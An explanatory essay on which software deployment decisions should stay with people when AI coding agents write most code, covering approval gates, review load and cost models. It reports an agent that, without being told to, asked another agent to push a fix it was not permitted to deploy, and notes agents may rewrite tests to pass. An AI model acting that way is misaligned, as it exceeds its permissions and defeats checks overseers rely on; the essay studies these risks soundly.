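# Human oversight of software deployments made by AI agents: which decisions should stay with people when implementation is cheap

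## How a software change reaches users, and which steps agents now take

Organisations constantly change the software they run. A bank corrects an error in its app, or a hospital adds a field to a form, and each change has to get from somebody's request into the system that people use. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these changes, and the writing took much of the time and money. Some companies now have most of their code written by coding agents, which are AI systems that can edit files, run tests and, where their owners permit, issue the commands that put a change into use. Which decisions a person should still make depends on what each step between request and release does.

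### From request to use

In an invented example, customers of an online shop email to ask for refunds, and two employees answer by hand. The website manager asks a coding agent to add a page where customers can request refunds themselves. This request goes through roughly the steps in *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to the software development lifecycle from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells a coding agent. Other companies arrange the steps differently, though most use the same names.

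A specification is a written statement of what the software should do. In the process that Anthropic recommends, the person with the idea explains it to the agent, which asks about scope, users and constraints and writes up the result. The product owner, who is responsible for what the product does, corrects the text and accepts or rejects it. The agent then drafts a fuller specification and flags any point where two company policies conflict. The shop's draft has to settle details that the manager's request left out, such as how old an order can be and when the page tells customers the money will arrive. Suppose the agent proposes refunds on anything delivered in the past 60 days, with payment within five days, and the manager accepts.

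Implementation turns that decision into working code or configuration. Anthropic has the agent first write a plan that lists the files it will change, the order of the work and the tests that will check the result. The agent can read the code but cannot edit it until an engineer accepts the plan. After that, the engineer may let the agent work without asking for confirmation of each edit.

Automated tests are small programs that run the changed software and check that it does what it should. One test might check that a refund request succeeds 59 days after delivery and is refused after 61. Another might press the button twice and check that the shop pays only once. An agent could make a failing test pass by rewriting the test, so Anthropic advises blocking edits to test files while an agent fixes a bug. Blocking edits doesn't help when the specification itself is wrong, because tests written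 for a 60-day limit would still pass even if the finance department would only have agreed to 30.

The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that waits for checks and approval before being merged into the shared code. A reviewer examines the change and may approve it, object to it or make no decision. The first reviewer is often an AI system, which can also approve changes where the company permits it. Anthropic suggests that this automated reviewer look for bugs, security weaknesses and departures from the specification and the plan, and that its findings alone neither approve nor block the change. Approval is the recorded act that lets a change proceed. Here it comes from a code owner, a person the organisation has made responsible for that part of the code, and the system that stores the code refuses the merge without it.

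No customer can see the refund page yet. Deployment puts it into production, the running system that real users depend on. Many companies deploy first to staging, a copy of that system used for testing. Anthropic would let the agent deploy freely in development and less freely in staging. For production, the agent prepares everything and a named release manager authorises the deployment.

Release makes the deployed change available to users, and it can come later than deployment. The shop might deploy the page on Monday with a configuration switch turned off, show it to one customer in a hundred on Tuesday, and widen the share over the following week while someone monitors errors and payments. A gradual release limits a fault's blast radius, which is how many users, systems and records it can affect. If the page causes problems, a rollback returns the system to its state before the change.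 Anthropic recommends making rollback a single command and rehearsing it regularly in staging.

### Four changes in one request

The manager made one request, and the code owner may well receive it as one pull request. It contains four different things:

- the layout of the page, with its form and its button
- an alteration to the live database, which needs a new field on every order to record whether the shop has refunded it
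- a sentence that promises customers their money within five days
- a new rule on who is eligible, where the two employees used to decide case by case.

The last two are probably the shortest edits, a line of text and a number. The four differ in what a mistake would cost.

### What "oversight" can mean

A company that says people oversee its agents could mean any of four acts. Specifying is deciding what the software should do. Verifying is checking whether a change does what its authors intended and has no harmful side effects. Approving is the recorded act described above, which either a person or a program can perform. Authorising is deciding to proceed, which requires someone entitled to decide for the organisation.

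At the shop, one of these acts can easily happen without the others. The code owner reads the pull request, finds the code sound and clicks the button, so she has verified the change, at least in part, and approved it. But nobody gave her the right to decide that the shop will refund two-month-old orders, and perhaps nobody gave the website manager that right either. If so, the rule can reach customers with every approval it needs but no authorisation. The head of finance does have that right, but probably could not tell whether the database alteration is safe.

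A sample script in Anthropic's playbook checks for approval without checking who gave it. The script runs before the agent executes a command and blocks any command containing the words "deploy" and "production" if a setting named RELEASE_APPROVAL is empty. Any text in that setting satisfies the check, whether the release manager, someone else or a program entered it. The script is only an illustration, and Anthropic notes that a company's gate also defines what counts as approval, such as an approved change ticket or the release manager's sign-off. A gate in real use would have to look up that ticket or sign-off and check who gave the approval.

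Verification is also easy to confuse with coordination, the work of agreeing on what to build, who is affected and when it happens. Checking whether a double click pays a customer twice is verification, because someone can run the page and find out. Coordination covers questions that no test can answer, such as whether the support team knows the page is coming, whether finance can pay within five days, and whether the launch should wait until after the holiday sales. According to Anthropic, requirements documents, estimation meetings and security reviews existed to force agreement during weeks or months of development. An agent may finish the refund page in an afternoon, but people are no faster at agreeing on it than before, and code reviewers have more to read.

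### Acting first, or watching

A person can oversee a step in two ways, usually called "in the loop" and "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the step cannot proceed until that person acts. Engineers call such a point an approval gate, and a company can require that the approval come from a person. With a human on the loop, the step proceeds by default while the person watches and can intervene. If the release manager is at lunch, the deployment goes ahead without her, whereas an approval gate would hold it until she approved it.

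Anthropic's coding agent supports hooks, which are scripts that run before an action and can allow it, block it or ask a particular person to approve it. Anthropic recommends requesting approval at the release stage rather than during implementation, where the requests would make every parallel session wait for a person.

After deployment, a fixed script with no AI in it compares a measure such as the error rate with its recent average. If the measure is one standard deviation from the average, the script logs it. At two, the script starts an agent that can investigate but change nothing. At three, the agent may open a pull request or trigger a procedure that people approved in advance. Anthropic gives rollback as one example. The person who approved the rollback procedure may have done so months earlier and may not know when it runs. Letting an agent trigger a rollback is slightly at odds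 with the playbook's governing principle that an agent may act up to the production gate but cannot pass it, because a rollback also changes production. It is defensible because a person made the decision beforehand, for a narrow class of cases.

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that responds to alerts. It can read production logs, write documents and post in company chat channels, but it has no permission to deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, the agent messaged a second agent that could write code and, without being told to, asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. If people had only been monitoring the agents, the outcome would have depended on someone noticing a chat message in time. Clinton concludes that companies should limit what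 an agent can access and do, including which other agents it can reach, and that instructions to the agent are no substitute for those limits.

### How much agents now do

Agents can take part in every step described so far, from drafting the specification to preparing the deployment, but published data on their use covers far fewer steps. Google and Anthropic have published figures for the share of code written by AI, and Anthropic has also published one for merged code. All are self-reported, and the two companies use different definitions of what they count.

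*Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (Semafor, 2026) reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The last figure came from the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said that engineers approve all of the code, as Keegan reported for Sherwood News. Their approval alone does not show how closely they review it.

By October 2026, Pichai was calling the share of code written by AI "meaningless", because AI influenced every part of the code that Google touched. Hindustan Times covered the interview in *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He preferred to talk about results. In the four weeks after the launch of Argon, Google's newest model, engineers submitted 30% more changes and rollbacks fell by a third. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* cautions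 that these figures do not establish how much of the improvement came from AI, or whether it will last. Four weeks is also a short time to find faults, and some of the changes may still need to be reversed.

Anthropic's numbers are higher. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The filing for the company's stock-market listing, described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, puts Claude's share of "contributions" to the codebase at more than 90% for September 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the filing doesn't define "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. The word could refer to a line, an edit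 or a whole set of changes. Anthropic is also counting the output of a product it sells, and it concedes in the filing that no third party has verified several of its internal metrics.

More than half of all Anthropic's code is merged through an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that works inside a company's chat channels, according to Clinton, whose undated article was online by August 2026. He adds that engineers own "final approval", but he also describes automated approvals, of which people check a sample. Anthropic sorts its code into risk tiers, and all changes in a tier receive the same level of human attention. Every change to some codebases still requires a person's approval, while changes elsewhere can be merged without it.

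Neither company is typical, and nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole. The closest estimate comes from a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, cited in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That figure includes code that AI helped with but didn't write, and it relies on people's guesses about their own work.

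None of these percentages measures deployments to production. A company whose agents write 90% of its code may still require a named person to authorise every deployment, or it may no longer require human approval at all.

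## Why cheaper implementation makes review and coordination weigh more

When agents write most of a company's code, the work that people still do takes up a larger share of the time between a request and its release. This assumes that implementation has become much cheaper, that review and coordination have not become cheaper at the same rate, and that every release needs all three. If so, a company that is short of reviewers cannot make up for it by writing more code, and review and coordination now limit how much it can release.

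Any of the premises could be false. Agents may save less time than they appear to, automated reviewers may make review take as little of people's time as coding, or a company may release code that nobody has examined. The evidence that implementation now takes less of people's time is fairly good. The weakest premise is that a release needs review, because companies can skip some of it and at least one has.

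### What faster coding saves on one change

Amdahl's law gives how much faster a whole process gets when one of its steps speeds up. If a step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

Suppose the online shop's refund page takes ten working days from request to release, and coding takes three of them. An agent that codes ten times faster cuts coding to 0.3 days and the total to 7.3, making the whole process 1.37 times faster. The other seven days grow from 70% of the total to 96%. Even instant coding would make the process only 1.43 times faster. The shop would save more time by leaving coding as it was and halving everything else, which would cut the total to 6.5 days.

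The result depends heavily on the assumption that coding takes 30% of the time. A programmer who works alone and spends 90% of the time coding would finish more than five times as fast with the same agent. The law also applies only if the steps don't overlap and the other steps take as long as before. An agent that helps write the specification would shorten those other steps, and one that produces a much larger pull request would probably lengthen them.

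Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, reaches a similar conclusion from experience in his blog post *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026). He passes on a rule of thumb that each layer of approval multiplies the elapsed time by ten. He estimates that a bug fix that takes 30 minutes to code takes about five hours if a colleague has to review it, about a week if a team of architects must first approve the design, and about three months if it needs a place in another team's schedule. Almost all of the added time is waiting, so an agent that writes the fix in three minutes saves only 27 minutes out of five hours. Pennarun gives no measurements and knows of no theory behind the factor of ten, so the rule is better evidence that most of the time is spent waiting than of the exact proportion.

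### What more changes do to a reviewer's queue

Amdahl's law applies here to a single change. When coding takes less effort, a company can also make more changes, which join the same reviewer's queue. In the simplest queue model, the average time from a pull request's arrival to the end of its review is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). The table shows this time for a reviewer who can complete 10 reviews a day.

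| Pull requests arriving per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a finished review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days |

In every row, the review takes a tenth of a day on average, and the rest of the time is waiting. Between the last two rows, arrivals rise by less than a fifth, but the total time quadruples. At 10 or more arrivals a day, the queue keeps growing, so the formula no longer gives an average.

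In the model, a single reviewer takes pull requests in order and never abandons one. Pull requests arrive at random and independently of one another, review times follow an exponential distribution, and the queue has had time to settle. Waits would be longer than the table shows if agents finished a batch of work at the same moment, and shorter with a second reviewer. Larger pull requests lengthen waits just as more pull requests do. If arrivals stay at 8 a day but bigger changes cut the reviewer's capacity from 10 to 8.5, the average time is again two days.

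The model also assumes that the reviewer works at the same pace however long the queue gets, which is hard to believe. A reviewer with 40 pull requests waiting can skim them, approve them without comment or leave them to an automated reviewer. Delays then stay short, but each change gets less scrutiny. Waiting times alone would not show this, so a study of the pressure on reviewers also has to look at what they did.

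### How one company's reviewers coped

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized business software company during a surge of this kind. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The researchers used company records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper's November 2026 version replaces the estimates published in July.

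The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person first used an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. They did not compare users directly with non-users because the early users already produced far more than their colleagues. This method, called a staggered difference-in-differences design because people start at different times, isolates the effect of AI only if the users' output would otherwise have changed by the same amount as their colleagues'. Output was flat in the months before people started using AI, which supports that assumption but cannot prove it.

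Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this to AI. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the levels of use reached by April 2026. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest grew with accumulated use. The size of the effect is uncertain, because two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The gain was also small and not significant in code repositories created before 2022.

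The code took less of people's time, but the company spent more on tools. Spending on Claude Code, its main coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Reviewers could not keep up. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more developers were submitting them, while the number of people acting as reviewers grew 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer therefore roughly doubled. Over the study period, He and colleagues found these changes in how the company reviewed its code:

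| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| at least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a review containing a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| a person's approval without comment, and no written review | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records don't show which. Because volume had tripled, people still commented on about two-thirds more pull requests in total than before. The number of reviewers grew by roughly the same proportion, which suggests that each had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review.

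The delays look much as expected from the queue model. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human review took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, the threshold peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more of them bypassed detailed review. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

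He and colleagues found no sign that faults increased suddenly. The share of pull requests that the company later reverted fell slightly, and developers who started using AI did not see a larger share of their work reverted. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-labelled change, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have simply been busier. These measures miss unnoticed defects, outages, and code that will be hard to maintain, and the company may have applied the AI label more often to safer changes. The company was also close to an ideal setting for AI tools, so others may gain less.

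These results are some evidence against the claim that a release needs human review. The company merged about a third of its pull requests without it, and the available measures show no harm. Either much of the earlier review was unnecessary, or the harm from dropping it takes longer to appear than the period studied.

By one measure, though, human review of agents' code became more common in public projects on GitHub, the largest site for hosting shared code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) that more than half of agents' merged pull requests received no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to 14%, the usual rate for pull requests by people. However, for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for pull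 requests by people was 21.5%. Agents' code therefore receives less independent review than people's code if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as a reviewer.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked for reasons why reviews become less thorough. They used a language model to sort 3,100 articles and Reddit threads by software practitioners, then mapped 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. According to these accounts, reviewers with more to read skim, and after weeks of this they lose the motivation to review well. Practitioners also report that AI-written code looks tidy, which makes reviewers less wary, and that when no person decided what the code should do, reviewers have nobody to ask and must work out its purpose themselves. The sample favours early adopters and companies with something to sell, and some of the articles may themselves be AI-generated,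 so the map is best read as a set of hypotheses.

*Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports a similar pattern at Salesforce, a large business software company, where the volume of code rose by about 30% and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 changed lines. Reviews took longer to complete each quarter, yet the time people spent reviewing the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. Appajodu and Boyapati concluded that reviewers were no longer engaging meaningfully with those changes. That is plausible, but the article is about the review system Salesforce built in response, and it does not include the underlying data.

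### Why a company may deploy work it has not checked

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers an economic theory of what happens when checking lags behind production. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, but most of the theory applies whether or not an AI system qualifies as AGI.) The theory models two costs. The cost to automate is what it takes to have an agent do a task, and it falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is what it takes a person to find out whether the agent did the task properly. Human time, human experience and the wait for results limit how far this second cost can fall. For example, even if an agent quickly writes a 60-day refund limit for a shop, the staff won't learn whether the limit invites abuse until months of refunds have come in.

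Catalini and colleagues call the distance between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap". They argue that early AI products fell largely outside this gap because a user can judge a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code within seconds. Longer tasks with higher stakes fall inside it. They sort work by whether it is cheap to automate and whether people can afford to verify it, and call work that meets only the first condition the "runaway risk zone".

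A company can have good financial reasons to deploy such work anyway. Suppose a check costs $1,000 and would catch a fault that has a 1% chance of occurring and would do $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is $2,000, so the check is worth its price. But if three-quarters of the damage falls on customers and other outsiders who cannot recover their losses, the company's own expected loss is only $500, and it saves money by skipping the check. Economists call the damage to outsiders an externality. Competition strengthens the incentive to skip checks, because a rival that does so can release sooner. Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules that would make companies bear more of the damage.

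Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of people who can check the work to shrink, for two reasons. First, people become experts through years of routine work, so when agents take over the tasks that junior staff used to learn from, fewer people become senior reviewers. The paper's term for this is the "Missing Junior Loop". Second, today's experts write down what they know in forms that train the systems that may replace them. Having AI check AI's work would ease the shortage, but Catalini and colleagues warn that systems with the same blind spots would give false confidence.

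All of this describes a model, in which the gap widens because one cost falls exponentially while human limits keep the cost of verification high. In software, the cost of verification can fall too. Good automated tests check thousands of cases in minutes, and a gradual release lets a company find a fault while few customers can see it. Catalini and colleagues themselves urge companies to invest in cheaper verification. The company studied by He and colleagues moved much of its review to software, as the theory would predict, but their data cannot show whether it shifted any costs onto outsiders.

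Evidence on skills is even more limited. Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) rated 26 aspects of their work with and without AI. They reported that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger less, had less control over the code's design and more often lost track of what it was supposed to do. Debugging, designing and keeping track of the code's purpose might help people develop the judgement a reviewer needs, but the survey did not test judgement and relied on developers' memories of their own work.

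### How much of the extra code reaches users

If review and coordination limit output, gains from AI tools should shrink between writing code and releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what the two did next. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds.

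| What the researchers counted | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers made 180% more commits but published only 30% more releases. A release here is a version that a project publishes on GitHub, so we can infer little from the figures about companies that update a website several times a day without publishing versions. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for internal use.

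Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. They estimate it at 0.25, close to the value of zero at which code and human effort would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If, for simplicity, code and human effort carry equal weight in one stage of production, the standard formula for output is (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), where *X* is the amount of code and *H* the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. With human effort unchanged, doubling the code raises output by 21% and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Any code beyond that adds less than 0.1 percentage points in total.

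The researchers inferred the 0.25 from the shrinking gains, so it describes the pattern but is not independent evidence that human work causes it. Some of the drop may have other causes. AI tools may write longer code for the same function, which would explain part of the fall after the first row, and a project that publishes a version every quarter may keep to that schedule even when it has more code. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use of new apps in the three months after each app's release. Users' attention may be a further limit, or the additional apps may not be very good.

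Company data show a similar gap. CircleCI (2026), which sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, analysed about 28 million runs of its customers' automated processes in September 2025. Average daily runs had risen 59% in a year, but the median team's had risen only 4%. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored the report, adds that the median team's runs on unfinished work rose 15%, while runs on the main branch, the shared code that companies usually release from, fell 7%. Thoughtworks concludes that most of the additional activity never reaches production. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but they count runs rather than deployments, and both companies sell services that address the problem.

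Surveys are more encouraging about speed. DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software professionals every year about throughput (how quickly and efficiently they deliver changes) and instability (which concerns the quality and reliability of their releases). In 2024 it found that teams using more AI had lower throughput. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, guessed from that result that the industry was speeding up the wrong step. DORA's newest report, *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), finds that AI adoption now goes with higher throughput. TechTarget's *Google DORA* reports that the previous year's delivery bottleneck had been resolved.

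DORA's respondents still reported more instability where they used more AI. DORA suggests that teams have adapted to work faster, but the systems around them cannot yet handle the pace safely. If so, strained review and testing have let more faults through to release, which a measure of speed would not show. But DORA's findings are correlations in what people report about their own organisations, and He and colleagues found no matching rise in reverts in one company's records. In a June 2026 report on return on investment, covered in @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), DORA treats an early fall in productivity as normal. It attributes the fall to the time people need to learn the tools, the extra work of verifying AI-written code, and delays in testing and change approval when developers produce code faster than those steps can handle.

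### What coordination costs, apart from review

Review cannot account for all of the lost time. Even if a reviewer answered every pull request within a minute, coordination would still take time because it requires agreement among people with different jobs and schedules.

The engineering blog Surfing Complexity attributes several common complaints about large companies to how much effort coordination takes. Employees complain about too many meetings and layers of management, which exist because people need to coordinate, and about isolated teams and duplicate systems, which exist because people avoid coordinating when they can. A reader who works in IT for a group of universities gave an example in the comments. One person asks for a copy of a live database for testing, while someone else needs certain data left out of the copy or cannot accept any downtime, and it is hard to make sure that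 everyone knows.

The time coordination takes depends more on the number of people involved than on the amount of code. If everyone affected by a change has to talk to everyone else, five people need 10 conversations and ten people need 45. Most companies avoid the worst of this by appointing someone to speak for each team. But an agent can edit code that belongs to four teams in one afternoon, and each of those teams may want a say. Much of the time is also spent waiting. The meeting may last half an hour, but the four teams may not all be free until the following Thursday.

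Production systems also limit how many changes can be deployed at once. If each change has a 1% chance of breaking a deployment, independently of the others, a deployment with 20 changes fails about 18% of the time, and one with 60 changes about 45% of the time. When a larger deployment fails, engineers also have more changes to search through for the cause. The programmer Kent Beck (2016) reports that Chuck Rossi, who managed releases at Facebook, observed that the company seemed able to handle a fixed number of changes in one deployment. To make more changes, Facebook had to deploy more often, and over five years it went from deploying its main website code weekly to deploying it three times a day.

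Beck suggests that the meetings engineers blame for stopping them from getting code out may exist because the company cannot deploy any more code. When people produce more changes than a deployment can absorb, the easiest response is to slow them down with meetings, reviews and handoffs, even though nobody intends it. Less then gets done, managers apply more pressure, and people under pressure make more mistakes, which reduces the number of changes that a deployment can safely carry. On this view, the company would have to deploy more often, or improve its tests and monitoring so that each deployment could carry more changes, because cancelling the meetings would not help.

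Beck is speculating, and his only data is Facebook's deployment schedule. If he is right, coding agents should lead to more meetings in companies that don't change their deployment process. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded as Beck would recommend, by changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, among other things.

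### Where cheap code removes coordination

Easier implementation can also reduce how much people need to coordinate. Meetings about a design are often long because everyone imagines something different. If an agent can build three versions of the refund page in a morning, the manager can show them to the support team and ask which one customers would understand. A wrong guess wastes an afternoon, so fewer people need to agree before work starts. Pennarun goes further, imagining several small teams inside a company competing to build the same component, with the best version winning.

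Agents can also reduce how many people need to agree on a change. Pennarun thinks they are good at refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, and at writing the tests that show whether the parts still work together. A company could use agents to split a large system into parts with clear boundaries, so that one small team can change its own part without consulting the others. He considers some extra code a small burden compared with the overhead of a bigger team that maintains everything together. He also calls for fewer layers of review, provided that companies first remove the causes of the mistakes that reviewers keep catching.

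Migrations are another case. When a company replaces an old software library, a central team traditionally asks every other team to update its own code, then spends months reminding them. With coding agents, the central team can prepare the updates itself and send each team a finished pull request. This replaces a long negotiation over schedules with a request for approval, but it also gives every reviewer another pull request to check, unless the company lets software approve routine updates.

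The limited evidence on coordination is mixed. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, developers said they talked through problems with colleagues less when they worked with AI. The agent may have answered questions they would otherwise have asked colleagues, or they may have skipped conversations they should have had. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) summarises work by Song and colleagues (2026), who found that open-source projects using an AI assistant received more contributions but also needed more coordination. Volunteers on such projects often contribute to code that somebody else maintains, so the person who saves time by using AI may not be the one who has to deal with the results. A company whose teams own separate parts of the code would have this problem less often.

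Prototypes and clean boundaries help most when people disagree about how something should work, and much less when they disagree about who will pay for it or be responsible for it. A team with three working versions of the refund page might agree by the end of the day on where the button goes, but the head of finance would still have to decide whether the shop can afford to refund orders that are 60 days old.

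## Reasons for keeping a decision with a person

People give four main reasons for leaving a decision, such as a shop's refund limit, with a person. The harm from a mistake might outweigh the effort of the review that would catch it. The person might know something that isn't in the code or tests. Only certain people are entitled to choose for the organisation. Someone has to be accountable for the outcome.

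The four reasons rest on different premises and may call for different approvers, but they are easy to confuse because each can lead a company to set up the same approval gate. Better agents could invalidate the argument about mistakes without weakening the argument about entitlement.

### Expected loss

A review is worth its cost when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where:

- *p* is the chance that the change is harmful
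- *d* is the share of harmful changes that only this reviewer would catch
- *L* is the loss from a harmful change that gets through
- *c* is the cost of the review, including the cost of delay.

Suppose one change in 200 is harmful (*p* = 0.5%), and that for 30% of harmful changes, the reviewer would catch the problem and nothing else would. The review then prevents a loss in 0.15% of cases. If a harmful change costs $2,000, the review is worth $3, or two minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour. If a harmful change costs $200,000, the review is worth $300, or more than three hours.

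Delay can cost more than the reviewer's time. If the shop spends $80 a day answering refund emails by hand, a page that waits a day for review costs it $80. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the cost of oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, their ability to work autonomously. To reduce the delay, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that when an action needs a person's approval, the software hold only the later actions that depend on its result and let the agent continue with the rest.

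Companies can easily overestimate *d*. A reviewer who finds 60% of harmful changes has a *d* of only 30% if automated tests would have caught half of those anyway. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that tests run beforehand cannot cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. Poor tests raise *d* by leaving more for the reviewer to catch, but reviewing only the finished output lowers it because the reviewer will miss much of what the tests left.

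The size of *L* depends largely on reach, speed of detection and reversibility. For a fault that does steady damage, a rough formula is:

*L* = (harm per user per hour × users affected × hours until the fault is fixed) + harm that nobody can undo

Suppose a faulty refund page costs the shop $500 an hour when every customer can use it, and the shop takes 40 hours to notice the fault and roll the page back. The loss is $20,000, so a review with the same *p* and *d* is worth $30. If only one customer in a hundred can see the page and the shop rolls it back within four hours, the loss is $20 and the review is worth 3 cents. (Detection may take longer when fewer customers run into the fault.) A gradual release and a fast rollback can therefore replace a good deal of review, but they do not reduce the last term in the formula, because rolling back the page does not recover money the shop has already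 paid to customers by mistake.

The test also treats each change separately, but one unreviewed error can spread through later unreviewed actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a model of what share of an agent's actions a company should leave unreviewed. If *r* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action and *β* is the strength of the spread, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (*r* − *h*) / (2*βh*), if the result is between 0 and 1. With *β* at 1.5, the company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed if *h* is 30% of *r*, but only 8% if *h* is 80% of *r*. Without any spread, reviewing nothing would be cheapest in both cases. The model assumes that a review removes all of the harm, so it overstates the value of review.

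Even rough estimates of *p*, *d* and *L* will usually show which changes deserve an hour of somebody's time and which deserve none, because losses differ between changes by a factor of a thousand or more. In borderline cases, a manager can choose numbers that give the desired answer, since nobody knows the three values precisely.

A harder objection to answer is that the argument stops working as agents improve. If *p* falls from 0.5% to 0.005%, a loss of $200,000 justifies only $3 of review, and a better automated reviewer would reduce *d* as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this consequence and recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable.

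A supporter of the argument should accept it too, because a rule based on costs should change when the costs do. But the company needs evidence that *p* has fallen, and rare harm is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.005% of changes are harmful, it would have to see about 60,000 similar changes in a row without a harmful one. Meanwhile, *L* may rise if the company gives better agents access to more systems.

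### Missing information

A person may also know something relevant that an agent cannot find in the code or the tests. The two employees who used to answer refund emails might have made exceptions for parcels that arrived damaged, without writing this down. If an agent then built a strict 60-day limit, the code would pass every test but end a practice that customers valued.

According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), an agent may need a person's judgement about the context, or need to find out what the person meant, even when the stakes are low and the action is reversible. Asking early can also save the agent from spending a lot of effort on the wrong task.

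The argument therefore gives more direct support to asking a question than to adding an approval gate. The best person to ask about damaged parcels is one of the two employees, who may never see a pull request, and the best time to ask is while the agent is drafting the specification. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command, so what the company shows that person also matters.

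A critic could reply that the company should give the agent the information. An agent that had read five years of refund emails might describe the employees' unwritten exceptions better than the employees could. More broadly, Catalini and colleagues criticise economic models that treat human judgement as the essential complement to AI, because they expect agents that plan, act and learn to take over more and more of that judgement.

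The critic is right about any fact that somebody has recorded, and a company that relies on a reviewer's memory would do better to write things down. But some facts are not recorded in time, such as a bank's warning by phone this morning that payments will be delayed. There are also questions that nobody has settled. If the head of finance has never considered how much cash the shop should risk to please customers, she has to decide, because no document contains the answer and even a better agent could not find one.

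### Authority

Even if an agent had all the relevant information and correctly predicted that a 60-day limit would earn the shop the most money, the shop would not have adopted that limit until someone entitled to choose for it had done so. An accountant may know which investment would suit a client best, but that doesn't give her the right to move the client's money. In a company, the owners give particular people the right to choose through their jobs.

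The main difficulty for this argument is that organisations routinely delegate authority, including to machines. A vending machine, for example, sells drinks without anyone approving each sale. If the head of finance can let two employees use their own judgement about refunds, it is hard to see why she could not let an agent do the same.

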